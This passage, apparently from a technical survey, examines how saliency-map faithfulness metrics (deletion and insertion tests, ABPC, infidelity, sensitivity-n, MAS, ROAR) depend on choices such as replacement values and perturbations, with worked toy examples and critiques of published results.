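Random noise favours no single colour, which is probably why Samek and colleagues used it. But it adds a fine texture that few photographs contain, and the result varies between runs.

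Sampling from other data means copying the patch from a random training image. Each patch is then a piece of a real photograph, but it doesn't fit its surroundings and may contain evidence for another class. Blücher and colleagues found that the model's confidence fell steeply with these patches, and they suggest that the contradictory information caused the drop. In a table, a random draw likewise gives each feature a realistic value but may produce a combination that never occurs.

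Inpainting fills the removed area with something that fits the rest of the image. Simple versions extend the surrounding pixels, as in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020). ROAD, a later test, fills pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise. The most elaborate versions use a diffusion model to generate realistic content. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue, where grey squares would look unlike anything on a real slide. In the comparison by Blücher's group, diffusion had the highest random-order scores on both versions of ResNet50.

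This is good evidence that the classifier copes with diffusion-filled images, but a replacement that changed no pixels would score best. If a diffusion model restores a dog's missing ear, the classifier's output stays high even though the ear mattered. Inpainting therefore measures what a feature adds beyond what the rest of the image implies, which is narrower than how much the classifier uses the feature. It is also slow, and the diffusion model may add an object from another class.

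Some models can run with features removed and nothing put in their place. A vision transformer treats each patch of an image as a separate token, so the tester can drop some tokens and run the model on the rest. In the examples from *Token-Based Detection*, vision transformers that discarded the masked patches still classified the images correctly. Blücher and colleagues found that dropping tokens and diffusion inpainting gave closely matching random-order scores, though the two methods work very differently. For text, the equivalent is to stop the model from attending to the removed words. Of the five replacement methods that Hase and colleagues tried on language models, this one and the placeholder reduced accuracy the least. Setting a word's internal representation to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than the placeholder did.

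### How the replacement changes a ranking of methods

The choice would matter less if it shifted every saliency method's score by the same amount. It doesn't. Blücher and colleagues give this example for three common methods, with the best first:

| Replacement | Ranking under MoRF | Ranking under LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients |
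| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient |

Changing the replacement moves integrated gradients from first to last under MoRF and from last to first under LeRF. The full experiment used 100 ImageNet images and 40 set-ups, combining five replacements, four patch counts and the two versions of ResNet50. MoRF produced 17 different rankings of the methods and LeRF produced 23. Someone who wanted a particular method to rank first could probably find a defensible set-up in which it did.

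The rankings differ mostly because the replacement limits how far a good map can beat random removal. With a harsh replacement, even random removal brings the output close to zero, so a good map can't do much better when the most relevant features are removed first (MoRF). With a gentle replacement, random removal barely lowers the output, so a good map can't do much better when the least relevant features are removed first (LeRF). ABPC, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, cancels the random curve. Blücher's group call it symmetric relevance gain. Using it reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. LRP scored 0.35, the gradient 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23.

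I think this is a good reason to report ABPC, but it doesn't prove that ABPC's ranking is correct, because a score can be consistent across 40 set-ups and still be wrong in all of them.

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared the gradient, LRP and KernelSHAP (which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features) on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, changing only the replacement. They measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. With uniform noise, the gradient scored 20.23, KernelSHAP 23.94 and LRP 25.19. With blur, LRP went from worst to best with 19.31, followed by the gradient with 22.96 and KernelSHAP with 24.87. They then searched for flattering settings by varying the replacement, the patch size and whether to normalise the scores. They could make any of the three methods win on a set of chest X-rays, but on ImageNet the gradient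 stayed first, although sometimes by a tiny margin.

Their remedy is to rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks. Over all four datasets, the average ranks were 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for the gradient, where lower is better. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so the averages hardly separate LRP from KernelSHAP.

A saliency method may also use its own replacement, called a baseline, which is chosen separately from the test's. Haug's group varied the baseline inside four saliency methods on five tabular datasets, but they always masked features with random noise in the test. Baselines near the typical data did well. Uniform random values and the most distant data point often failed to beat a random baseline, although earlier work on images had found uniform values competitive. Advice about baselines may therefore not carry over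 from images to tabular data.

A saliency method has an advantage when it replaces removed features the same way the test does. Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage with Shapley values, the averages that KernelSHAP estimates. In a test that filled removed regions from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same filling and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. The lower score still beat LRP's 0.35, so the matching replacement explains only part of the lead over LRP.

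### Patch size, number of steps and the class scored

Small patches give a detailed curve but need many runs of the model. Removing 28 pixels at a time from a 28×28 digit takes 28 runs per image, and removing them one at a time takes 784. Removing a few scattered pixels can also work like an adversarial attack. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports that the curve for integrated gradients had by far the steepest initial fall and then levelled off, and connects this pattern with adversarial examples. Large patches avoid this, but one patch may cover both an important detail and a lot of background.

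How well a replacement works depends on patch size. In the experiment by Blücher's group, simple fills such as the mean did less damage in large patches, whereas inpainting worked better in small ones, presumably because a small hole is easier to fill convincingly. Simple fills also worked better when patches followed the outlines of objects, but an outline can itself reveal what the object was.

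Stopping early keeps the altered images closer to real ones. But it also adds another setting that someone could choose to suit their method, as Wickstrøm and colleagues point out. It seems safest to fix the cut-off beforehand and report both the full curve and its first part.

The tester must also decide which class's probability to record. If the model classifies a wolf as a husky, changes in the probability of "husky", the predicted class, show which pixels led to that prediction, which is usually what the map is meant to explain. The probability of "wolf", the true class, starts low and may even rise as the misleading evidence is removed. The predicted and true classes are the same whenever the model is right, so the choice matters most for inaccurate models. Because probabilities must add up to 1, if grey squares increase the evidence for "checkerboard", the probability of "husky" falls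 even when the evidence for it hasn't changed. Recording the logit, the class's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities, avoids this problem.

### Training the model on altered inputs

A tester can train the model on images that contain the replacement instead of looking for a harmless one. ROAR, the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, does this with a new model for each saliency method. Training with random masks allows a single model to be used for every method, and since the masks are placed independently of the image's content, their positions can't reveal the class.

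Hase and colleagues applied the idea to text. For every training example, they added a copy that had the same label but kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On texts with words missing, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models, and the differences between the replacements almost disappeared.

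Training on incomplete texts changed the explanation scores a lot. Hase's group compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a few words that nearly always lead to the same prediction, on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one follows from the other. Anchors had the better sufficiency for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0 for LIME, where lower is better), but LIME was ahead for models trained on incomplete texts (27.1 against 31.0). The extra training also often made scores worse overall. Trying random subsets of words on SNLI gave a sufficiency of −1.5 for ordinary models, which were slightly more confident about a fragment than about the full text, and 15.4 for models with the extra training. Hase's group conclude that out-of-distribution inputs make these scores easier to optimise because fragments that push the confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find.

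Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use much milder training because their test removes only one patch at a time. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune an existing network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), setting one random patch to zero in half of the images. Then they delete each patch in turn, record the drop in the logit, and compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the map's total score in each patch. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one averages 0. In the toy model the drops are 4, 2, 1 and 0, so map A gets 1 and map B gets 0.4.

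The fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9%, and from 41.9% to 54.0% when the most damaging patch was deleted from each image. The ranking of 23 saliency methods changed little when random values or blur replaced the zeros in both fine-tuning and testing. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.99 for random values and 0.96 for blur. This contrasts sharply with the 17 and 23 rankings above, although deleting one patch also changes an image much less than deleting most of it.

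The test ranked methods similarly with and without fine-tuning (correlation 0.89), but the top methods differed. Grad-CAM and its relatives led on the network without fine-tuning, and integrated gradients with a uniform random baseline led on the fine-tuned one. It beat the version with a zero baseline even though the test inserted zeros, so matching the test's replacement isn't always an advantage. The best score for any general-purpose method on ResNet-50 was only 0.25.

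Deleting one patch at a time would make both dogs in the two-dogs example appear irrelevant. Hesse and colleagues accept this as an approximation. The score is also coarse because it doesn't measure the ranking within a patch.

*F-Fidelity* (2024), by Zheng and colleagues, keeps the number of missing features small in another way. According to Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, it removes only part of the features that a map ranks as relevant or irrelevant, with optional fine-tuning. To check the metric, Zheng's group added increasing amounts of random error to a saliency method, so they knew in advance how the degraded versions should rank. *F-Fidelity* recovered this order better than existing metrics on images, time series and text. They also report that, for a faithful method, the metric can reveal how many features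 the true explanation contains. The check is sensible, but it assumes that the original method was good enough for added error to make it worse, and it compares versions of one method rather than rival methods.

Strictly speaking, the fine-tuned model is no longer the one that the maps were supposed to explain, and Singh and colleagues object to this whole family of metrics for that reason. Hesse and colleagues offer evidence that the change is small. The probability of the target class differed by an average of 0.049 between the original and the fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Grad-CAM maps differed by an average of 0.047 for the first pair and 0.193 for the second. Because these are averages, the results for a single image could still differ considerably.

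Hase's group avoid the problem by recommending that people use the specially trained model for the task itself, so that they test the same model they rely on. If a model is already in service and nobody may change it, a fine-tuned copy can help people choose a saliency method, but it can't verify an individual map of the original model.

### A breast MRI case study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show the effects of these choices in a medical setting. They used 1,022 MRI samples from the public part of the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025, each showing a single breast and labelled no lesion, benign or malignant. They split the data by patient into 792 training, 114 validation and 116 test samples. The model is a transformer that processes each volume slice by slice and then combines the slices. Its accuracy is only 57%, though it does better at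 separating malignant cases from the rest (an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The tests covered seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention shows how strongly the final layer attends to each patch, and attention rollout combines the attention of all layers. Neither is specific to a class. The other five use gradients for a chosen class: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that combine gradients with attention (Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR). Each test removed or restored patches in steps of 5%.

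There were four replacements. The scans' intensities had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and "black" and "white" were −10 and +10, well outside anything in the test scans. The third was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer so that it takes no part in the computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for the class-specific methods, with lower better:

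| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The test is nearly useless with black patches. The best map beats a random order by only 0.009, the confidence intervals overlap, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps lead by 0.176, but almost all of that increase comes from the random order scoring worse, since the maps themselves barely improve. A likely reason is that a few impossible black patches make the model give nearly the same answer for every scan. If the score is the probability of the true class, a model that always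 gave the same answer would average exactly one third over the three classes, and 0.355 is close to that.

Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM are the top two methods in every column of Poolpol and colleagues' table, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. The choice of replacement changes how clearly the test separates good maps from bad ones. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The lower places are less certain because the paper reports two scores for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 in this table and about 0.446 in another. The second score would put GMAR behind HiResCAM. The 0.412 is identical to Grad-SAM's figure, so it may be a copying error.

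The choice of which part of the curve to score also made a small difference. Over the first 30% of removals, gradient attention rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117. On insertion, Grad-CAM led with 0.637, followed by gradient attention rollout with 0.621 and random with 0.505.

A more important pitfall is comparing methods that use the target class with methods that don't. To make the comparison fair, the group averaged each class-specific method's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, and gradient attention rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409. This made last-layer attention competitive, at 0.407. Much of the gradient methods' apparent advantage therefore came from using the target class.

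Looking at the maps would not have shown which methods were better. Most class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their scores differed considerably, and the two best methods produced visibly different maps for a breast without a lesion.

The study covers only one task, one architecture and 116 test scans. The group argue that the model's modest accuracy doesn't invalidate the results, because a faithful map should reflect a poor model as well as a good one. That is right in principle, but they also list the choice between predicted and true class as something that affects the outcome, and they don't say which they used. The two classes differ for the 43% of test scans that the model misclassified. Attention masking also doesn't fully avoid the out-of-distribution problem. It keeps strange intensities out of the scan, but a model trained on whole scans hasn't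 learned to classify partial ones.

### Signs that the replacement drives the result

The clearest sign of a poor replacement is that removing features in random order cuts the score about as fast as following the map does, as in the black column. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds random masking to its comparisons to expose this flaw. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends a brute-force search for the order that lowers the output fastest. If even that order hardly beats a random one, no map can do well with that replacement. If it beats random easily and the map doesn't, the problem is more likely to be the map.

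It also helps to check what the model predicts for the altered images. If photographs of dogs, boats and teapots are all assigned to the same class after a few removals, the patches are causing that prediction. Another sign is that the probability of the original class falls while the highest probability for any class rises again, which means the model has become confident in a different class.

On images with a dark background, a flat curve may only mean that the replacement matched the original pixels. The tester can check this by counting how many pixel values changed. The tester can also repeat the test with a very different replacement, such as blur if the first was noise. If a different method scores best the second time, the test hasn't shown which method is better.

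## Testing the size of the scores as well as their order

AOPC and the deletion and insertion areas use only the order of a map's scores, so maps that look very different can get the same result. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022), Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère altered the scores of one map of a bird photograph to make the highlight more and more concentrated. All four versions had identical deletion and insertion areas.

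The size of a score matters when people read it as an amount. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit records. A customer would want to know how much of the premium each item in the record accounts for, which a ranking doesn't show.

### Completeness

Write φ_i for the score of feature i and x′ for the baseline. A map satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline:

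φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N = f(x) − f(x′)

The test requires running the model twice, and the only choice is the baseline. Because exact equality is a strict requirement, DFKI's catalogue suggests reporting the relative gap between the two sides instead.

The plain gradient can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets a score of zero, although it accounts for the whole difference in output from the baseline.

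Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the toy model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄, the correct map A = (4, 2, 1, 0) and the wrong map B = (1, 4, 2, 0) both add up to 7, so both pass. Two reasonable methods can also pass with different scores. For f(x) = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the scores (1, 0) and Shapley values give (½, ½). Both add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

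Integrated gradients satisfies completeness in theory. If it fails a completeness test, the tester probably averaged the gradient over too few points between the baseline and the input.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues extended completeness to smaller groups of features. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every group S of n features,

sum of φ_i over S = f(x) − f(x with S set to zero)

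When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a baseline of zero. When n is 1, each feature's score must equal the drop in output when only that feature is removed. The Occlusion-1 method satisfies sensitivity-1 automatically because it uses those drops as its scores.

No map can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, so Ancona and colleagues measure how close each method comes. They pick 100 random groups of n features. For each group, they add up the scores, set the features to zero and record the fall in output. They compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the falls, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relation. They repeat this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features, and average the results over 1,000 inputs from each dataset.

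The experiment covered handwritten digits (two types of network, with four different nonlinear functions), CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs and film reviews. Ancona and colleagues published the correlations as curves, which show these patterns:

- Occlusion-1 started at a perfect correlation for single features and fell steadily as the groups grew, in every experiment.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures each unit's activity against its activity at the baseline, were better suited to large groups. The two had nearly the same curves except where the network multiplied features together.
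- On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave the same scores, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. Each word apparently contributed to this network's output regardless of its context.
- On Inception V3, a large ImageNet network, the gradient-based methods were often wrong about whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in order of their scores. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Occlusion-1 changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients changed it faster. Integrated gradients had given high scores to the empty middle of the digit. The researchers suggest that no single pixel there mattered much, but that several together did. A method can therefore look good when n, the number of pixels removed together, is 1 and poor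 when it is 100, so a reported correlation is hard to interpret without n.

In the toy model, map A has a correlation of 1.0 and map B has 0.2. Each value stays the same for groups of one, two or three features because the model is additive. Only one group contains all four features, so the correlation is undefined at that size.

### Correlations for single features and for steps of a removal test

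Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, use a simpler version, often called faithfulness correlation. The tester removes one feature at a time, records the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlates the drops with the scores:

faithfulness = correlation between φ_i and f(x) − f(x without i), over all features i

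One study compared LIME and SHAP (the Shapley-value approach behind KernelSHAP) with its own type of model on small tabular datasets. The model's output is a sum, θ₁(x)·x₁ + θ₂(x)·x₂ + …, in which a neural network sets the coefficients θ for each input. These coefficients also serve as the explanation. To remove a feature, the tester sets its coefficient to zero and leaves the input unchanged, so no replacement value is needed.

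This is an advantage over painting pixels black, but it also favors their own model over LIME and SHAP. The test removes the same coefficients that their model uses as scores, so a strong correlation is partly built in.

The test also fails on the two dogs, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), because both drops are zero and the correlation doesn't exist.

Gomez and colleagues instead take the drops from an ordinary deletion test. Let c_k be the class score after k removals and s_k the saliency score of the area that the next removal covers. Then

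deletion correlation = correlation between s_k and c_k − c_(k+1), over all steps k

Insertion correlation instead uses the rises c_(k+1) − c_k during an insertion test. In the toy model, map A's drops are 4, 2, 1 and 0, which match its scores, so its deletion correlation is 1.0. For map B, the deletion test removes x₂, x₃, x₁ and x₄ in that order. The drops are 2, 1, 4 and 0 and the scores are 4, 2, 1 and 0, so the correlation is again 0.2.

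In a real network, the drop in the class score when a region is removed also depends on which regions have already been removed. For example, if an image shows two dogs against an irrelevant background, and either dog alone is enough to keep the "dog" score high, the sensible saliency scores are ½ for each dog and 0 for the background. Removing the first dog leaves the class score unchanged, and the whole drop comes when the second is removed, so this map gets a deletion correlation of only 0.5.

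Gomez and colleagues tested five methods on a ResNet50 trained to recognise bird species. The table leaves out Ablation-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. Score-CAM, another variant, weights the internal activations by the model's confidence instead of by gradients.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
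| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.35 | −0.12 |

RISE has by far the best deletion correlation but one of the worst deletion areas, so the two metrics measure different things. The insertion correlations are all slightly below zero. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the sizes of the saliency scores reflect the effect on the output no better than random values would. The step-by-step method may partly explain this. If the class score stays low until enough of the bird is visible and then jumps, the largest rises come after the highest-scoring regions are in place.

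They wanted to measure calibration, meaning that an area with twice the score should have twice the effect. A correlation doesn't fully test this. Adding 1 to every score in map A gives (5, 3, 2, 1). The score of x₁ is then no longer twice that of x₂, but the correlation is still 1.0.

### Infidelity

Infidelity measures the gap between predicted and actual changes in the output directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

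infidelity = E[ (I₁φ₁ + … + I_Nφ_N − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

where I is a random perturbation, I_i is the amount that the tester subtracts from feature i, and E is the average over many draws of I. The sum is the output change that the map predicts, and the rest is the change that occurs. Lower is better, and zero means that every prediction was exact.

In this formula, each score is a rate, the change in output per unit of change in the feature. Some maps, such as integrated gradients, give scores in units of output instead. For these, I_i is 1 if the tester removes the feature and 0 otherwise. The distinction doesn't matter in the toy model, where every feature equals 1.

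Suppose the tester removes one feature of the toy model at a time, each equally often. Map B predicts drops of 1, 4, 2 and 0, but the real drops are 4, 2, 1 and 0. The squared errors are 9, 4, 1 and 0, and their average is 3.5. The table adds three other maps. The rescaled column gives the lowest infidelity each map can reach when all its scores are multiplied by the same number.

| Map | Sum of scores (should be 7) | Correlation | Infidelity | Infidelity, rescaled |
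|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 2, 1, 0) | 7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (1, 4, 2, 0) | 7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.92 |
| A doubled: (8, 4, 2, 0) | 14 | 1.0 | 5.25 | 0 |
| A plus 1: (5, 3, 2, 1) | 11 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Flat: (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75) | 7 | none | 2.19 | 2.19 |

Doubling map A leaves its ranking and correlation perfect but makes its infidelity worse than B's. That penalty is right if the scores are meant as amounts of output, because every prediction is now twice as large as it should be. But many methods give scores in arbitrary units, and penalising those for their scale would be pointless. Yeh and colleagues therefore rescale each map before scoring it, which returns the doubled map's infidelity to 0 but brings B's only to 2.92. Rescaled infidelity can't detect a map that is wrong by a constant factor, although completeness can.

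The flat map gives every feature the same score, so it can't show which feature matters, yet it beats B with or without rescaling. This happens because a large score in the wrong place adds more squared error than equal scores do. A flat map is therefore a useful control here, just as a random ranking is for AOPC.

### The perturbation decides which map is best

The tester must choose how to draw I. Yeh and colleagues suggest replacing the whole input with a baseline, replacing it with a baseline plus random noise, or removing random groups of features. For images they prefer to remove random squares, because when scattered pixels are removed, the neighbouring pixels still contain most of the missing information.

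Once the tester has chosen, the map with the lowest infidelity is the solution to a regression problem, which is to find the scores that best predict the output changes from the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove that several known methods are solutions for particular choices:

| Perturbation | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| The whole input, replaced by a fixed baseline | Any map that satisfies completeness, such as integrated gradients |
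| One feature, changed by a tiny amount | The gradient |
| One feature, set to zero | Occlusion-1 |
| Random groups set to zero, mostly very small or very large ones | Shapley values |

The choice of perturbation can decide which map does better, as the choice of replacement value can in a removal test. In the example of the two dogs, removing one dog at a time never changes the output, so a map with scores (0, 0) has an infidelity of 0 and the map with (½, ½) has 0.25. If the tester removes both at once, (½, ½) has an infidelity of 0 and (0, 0) has 1.

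The perturbation in Yeh and colleagues' main experiment particularly suits Square, a new method they included in the comparison. They averaged infidelity over 50 images from each dataset, with 1,000 random squares per image, and Square is built to solve the regression problem for random squares. All the maps in the table are in units of output, so the gradient and guided backpropagation maps were multiplied by the input.

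| Method | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Square has the lowest infidelity on every dataset, as Yeh and colleagues expected. KernelSHAP comes second on both datasets where they report it. Like Square, it fits its scores to the removal of random groups. When they switched to KernelSHAP's own perturbation, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity instead. They present this as a check on the theory, and it is a good one, but it also means we can't conclude from the figures that Square is better in general.

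The values can't be compared across datasets either, because infidelity is in squared units of output. It's also unclear from the values alone how bad a 16 is. Rescaling can always multiply a map by zero, so no rescaled map can have a higher infidelity than a map of all zeros (5.25 in the toy model). Yeh and colleagues don't report this limit. On CIFAR-10, three methods score within 0.04 of each other, and they may all be close to the limit.

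The comparison would be fairer if researchers chose the perturbation beforehand, based on how the maps will be used, and repeated the test with a perturbation that matches none of the methods. For example, if people will use the maps to decide which part of a scan to re-examine, removing connected regions makes more sense than removing scattered pixels.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They made images with a bird or a frog on one side and a caption on the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps from four methods and tried to say which side the model was using.

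| Method | Infidelity | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Lowest-infidelity map | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, which Yeh and colleagues take as support for the measure. But each method received only 32 answers, so 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53 correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, and guessing would give 16. The evidence therefore depends on the last row, whose map was fitted to the removal of the left or right half of the image, the same thing people had to judge. The study shows that a map fitted to the question people are asked can help them a lot, but it provides little evidence about whether small differences in infidelity matter.

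### Magnitude-aligned scoring

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) extends the deletion and insertion tests with a penalty for scores of the wrong size. It describes two faults in tests that use only the ranking. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result, even though the map then gives importance to features that have none. Faint noise over the whole background also barely worsens the result, because the noisy pixels still rank last.

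Their method, magnitude-aligned scoring or MAS, compares two curves during an insertion test. The response curve is the class probability after k steps, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The density curve is the share of the map's total score that the tester has used up:

density(k) = sum of |φ_i| over the top k features / sum of |φ_i| over all features

The penalty at each step is the absolute difference between the curves. The insertion version of MAS is the area under the response curve minus the area under the penalty curve, so a higher score is better. The deletion version uses falling curves and adds the penalty, so a lower score is better.

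In the toy model, map A's two curves coincide, so its insertion score stays at 0.732. Map B's score falls from 0.554 to 0.375. Adding 1 to every score in A lowers its MAS to 0.648, while doubling every score has no effect because each score's share of the total stays the same. Walker and colleagues intend both results because they care about the ratios between scores.

In the two-dog example, inserting one dog is enough to raise the response to 1. The map (½, ½, 0) has then used only half of its total, so its MAS is 0.667. The map (1, 0, 0), which gives all the credit to one dog, gets 0.833. When features are redundant, the insertion version gives a higher score to a map that leaves out part of the evidence.

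Walker and colleagues tested MAS on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs. They added either a constant or noise to maps from three methods and measured how much each score changed relative to its original value. Adding the constant left the ranking scores unchanged but changed the MAS scores by between 20 and 28 on the same scale. This confirms that MAS responds to the size of a map's values, as its formula implies.

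They also used 5,000 images to check whether each score ranks the three methods in the same order on every image. With a ResNet-101 network on ImageNet, agreement (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. On the aerial photographs, agreement for insertion rose from 0.015 to only 0.158.

MAS's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate, because a score that measured only how tidy a map looks would also be consistent. Walker and colleagues deliberately chose maps that look very different, and MAS consistently put the cleanest method, guided backpropagation, first and the noisiest last. In their example of a warplane, ordinary insertion scores a noisy variant of integrated gradients slightly above guided backpropagation (0.992 against 0.975), while MAS scores it below (0.809 against 0.908). They treat the reversal as a correction, but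 they have no independent evidence that the model ignored the noisy pixels.

MAS was also more consistent than the ranking scores when the replacement value changed, in all 24 comparisons. This is partly automatic, because the density curve depends only on the map, so half of what goes into the penalty stays the same whatever replaces the pixels.

### Which maps each test suits

A size test is fair only if the scores are meant to be amounts, and in many maps they aren't. RISE scores a feature by the model's average confidence while that feature is visible. With random masks that keep each feature half the time, it would give the toy model's features scores of 5.5, 4.5, 4 and 3.5. These scores are correct by RISE's own definition, and their ranking and correlation are perfect. But they add up to 17.5, and the rescaled infidelity is 1.36, because even the useless x₄ has a score that includes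 output from other features visible at the same time.

| Type of map | What a score stands for | Tests of size that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values | A share of the output change from the baseline | All |
| Occlusion-1 | The drop when that feature alone goes | All except completeness, which it satisfies only by luck unless the model is additive |
| Gradient with its sign | Output change per unit of input | Infidelity with small changes; the others only after multiplying by the input |
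| Absolute gradient, Grad-CAM | Strength without negative evidence | Deletion and insertion correlation and MAS, with caution |
| RISE | Average confidence while the feature is visible | Correlations |
| Attention weights | An internal quantity of the model | None without further argument |

The sign of a score matters because removing a feature sometimes raises the output. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute gradient out of their comparison because it gives positive scores to evidence both for and against a class. Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero, so it can't predict a rise either.

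Gomez and colleagues also caution that the low correlations in their results don't make the methods unsatisfactory, because nobody designed the methods to be calibrated. For maps from such methods, a tester can instead check the order of the scores, with a removal test or a rank correlation like the one Hesse and colleagues used. Anchors only selects a set of words without ranking them, so its output suits comprehensiveness and sufficiency but none of the tests of size.

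## Retraining on images with the salient pixels removed or kept

A retraining test deals with out-of-distribution inputs by training a new model on the altered images, so that grey patches are part of its training data. The test has two versions that measure different things, though surveys often describe them as one. A tester can remove the salient pixels from every image and check whether the new model does badly, or keep only the salient pixels and check whether it does well.

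A small dataset shows the difference. It has two equally common classes, 0 and 1, and three features. x₁ always equals the class, x₂ equals it in 80% of examples, and x₃ is a coin toss. The table gives the best accuracy (%) that a new model can reach when the tester applies the same ranking to every example:

| Ranking | Top one removed | Top two removed | Only top one kept | Only top two kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
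| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 80 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 100 | 100 | 50 | 80 |

With a good ranking, accuracy should be low after removing the top features and high after keeping only those features. The last ranking, which puts the coin toss first, fails both tests. Only removal distinguishes the other two, because x₁ alone gives perfect accuracy and keeping a second feature can't improve on that.

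### ROAR, KAR and the control maps

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called the two tests ROAR, for remove and retrain, and KAR, for keep and retrain. (The conference version appeared in 2019.) ROAR works like this:

1. Train a model on the original images and compute a saliency map for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
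2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the channel mean. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which gives five altered copies of the dataset.
3. For each copy, train a new model with the same architecture from random starting weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies, because two runs on the same data give slightly different models.
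5. Do all of this again with control maps.

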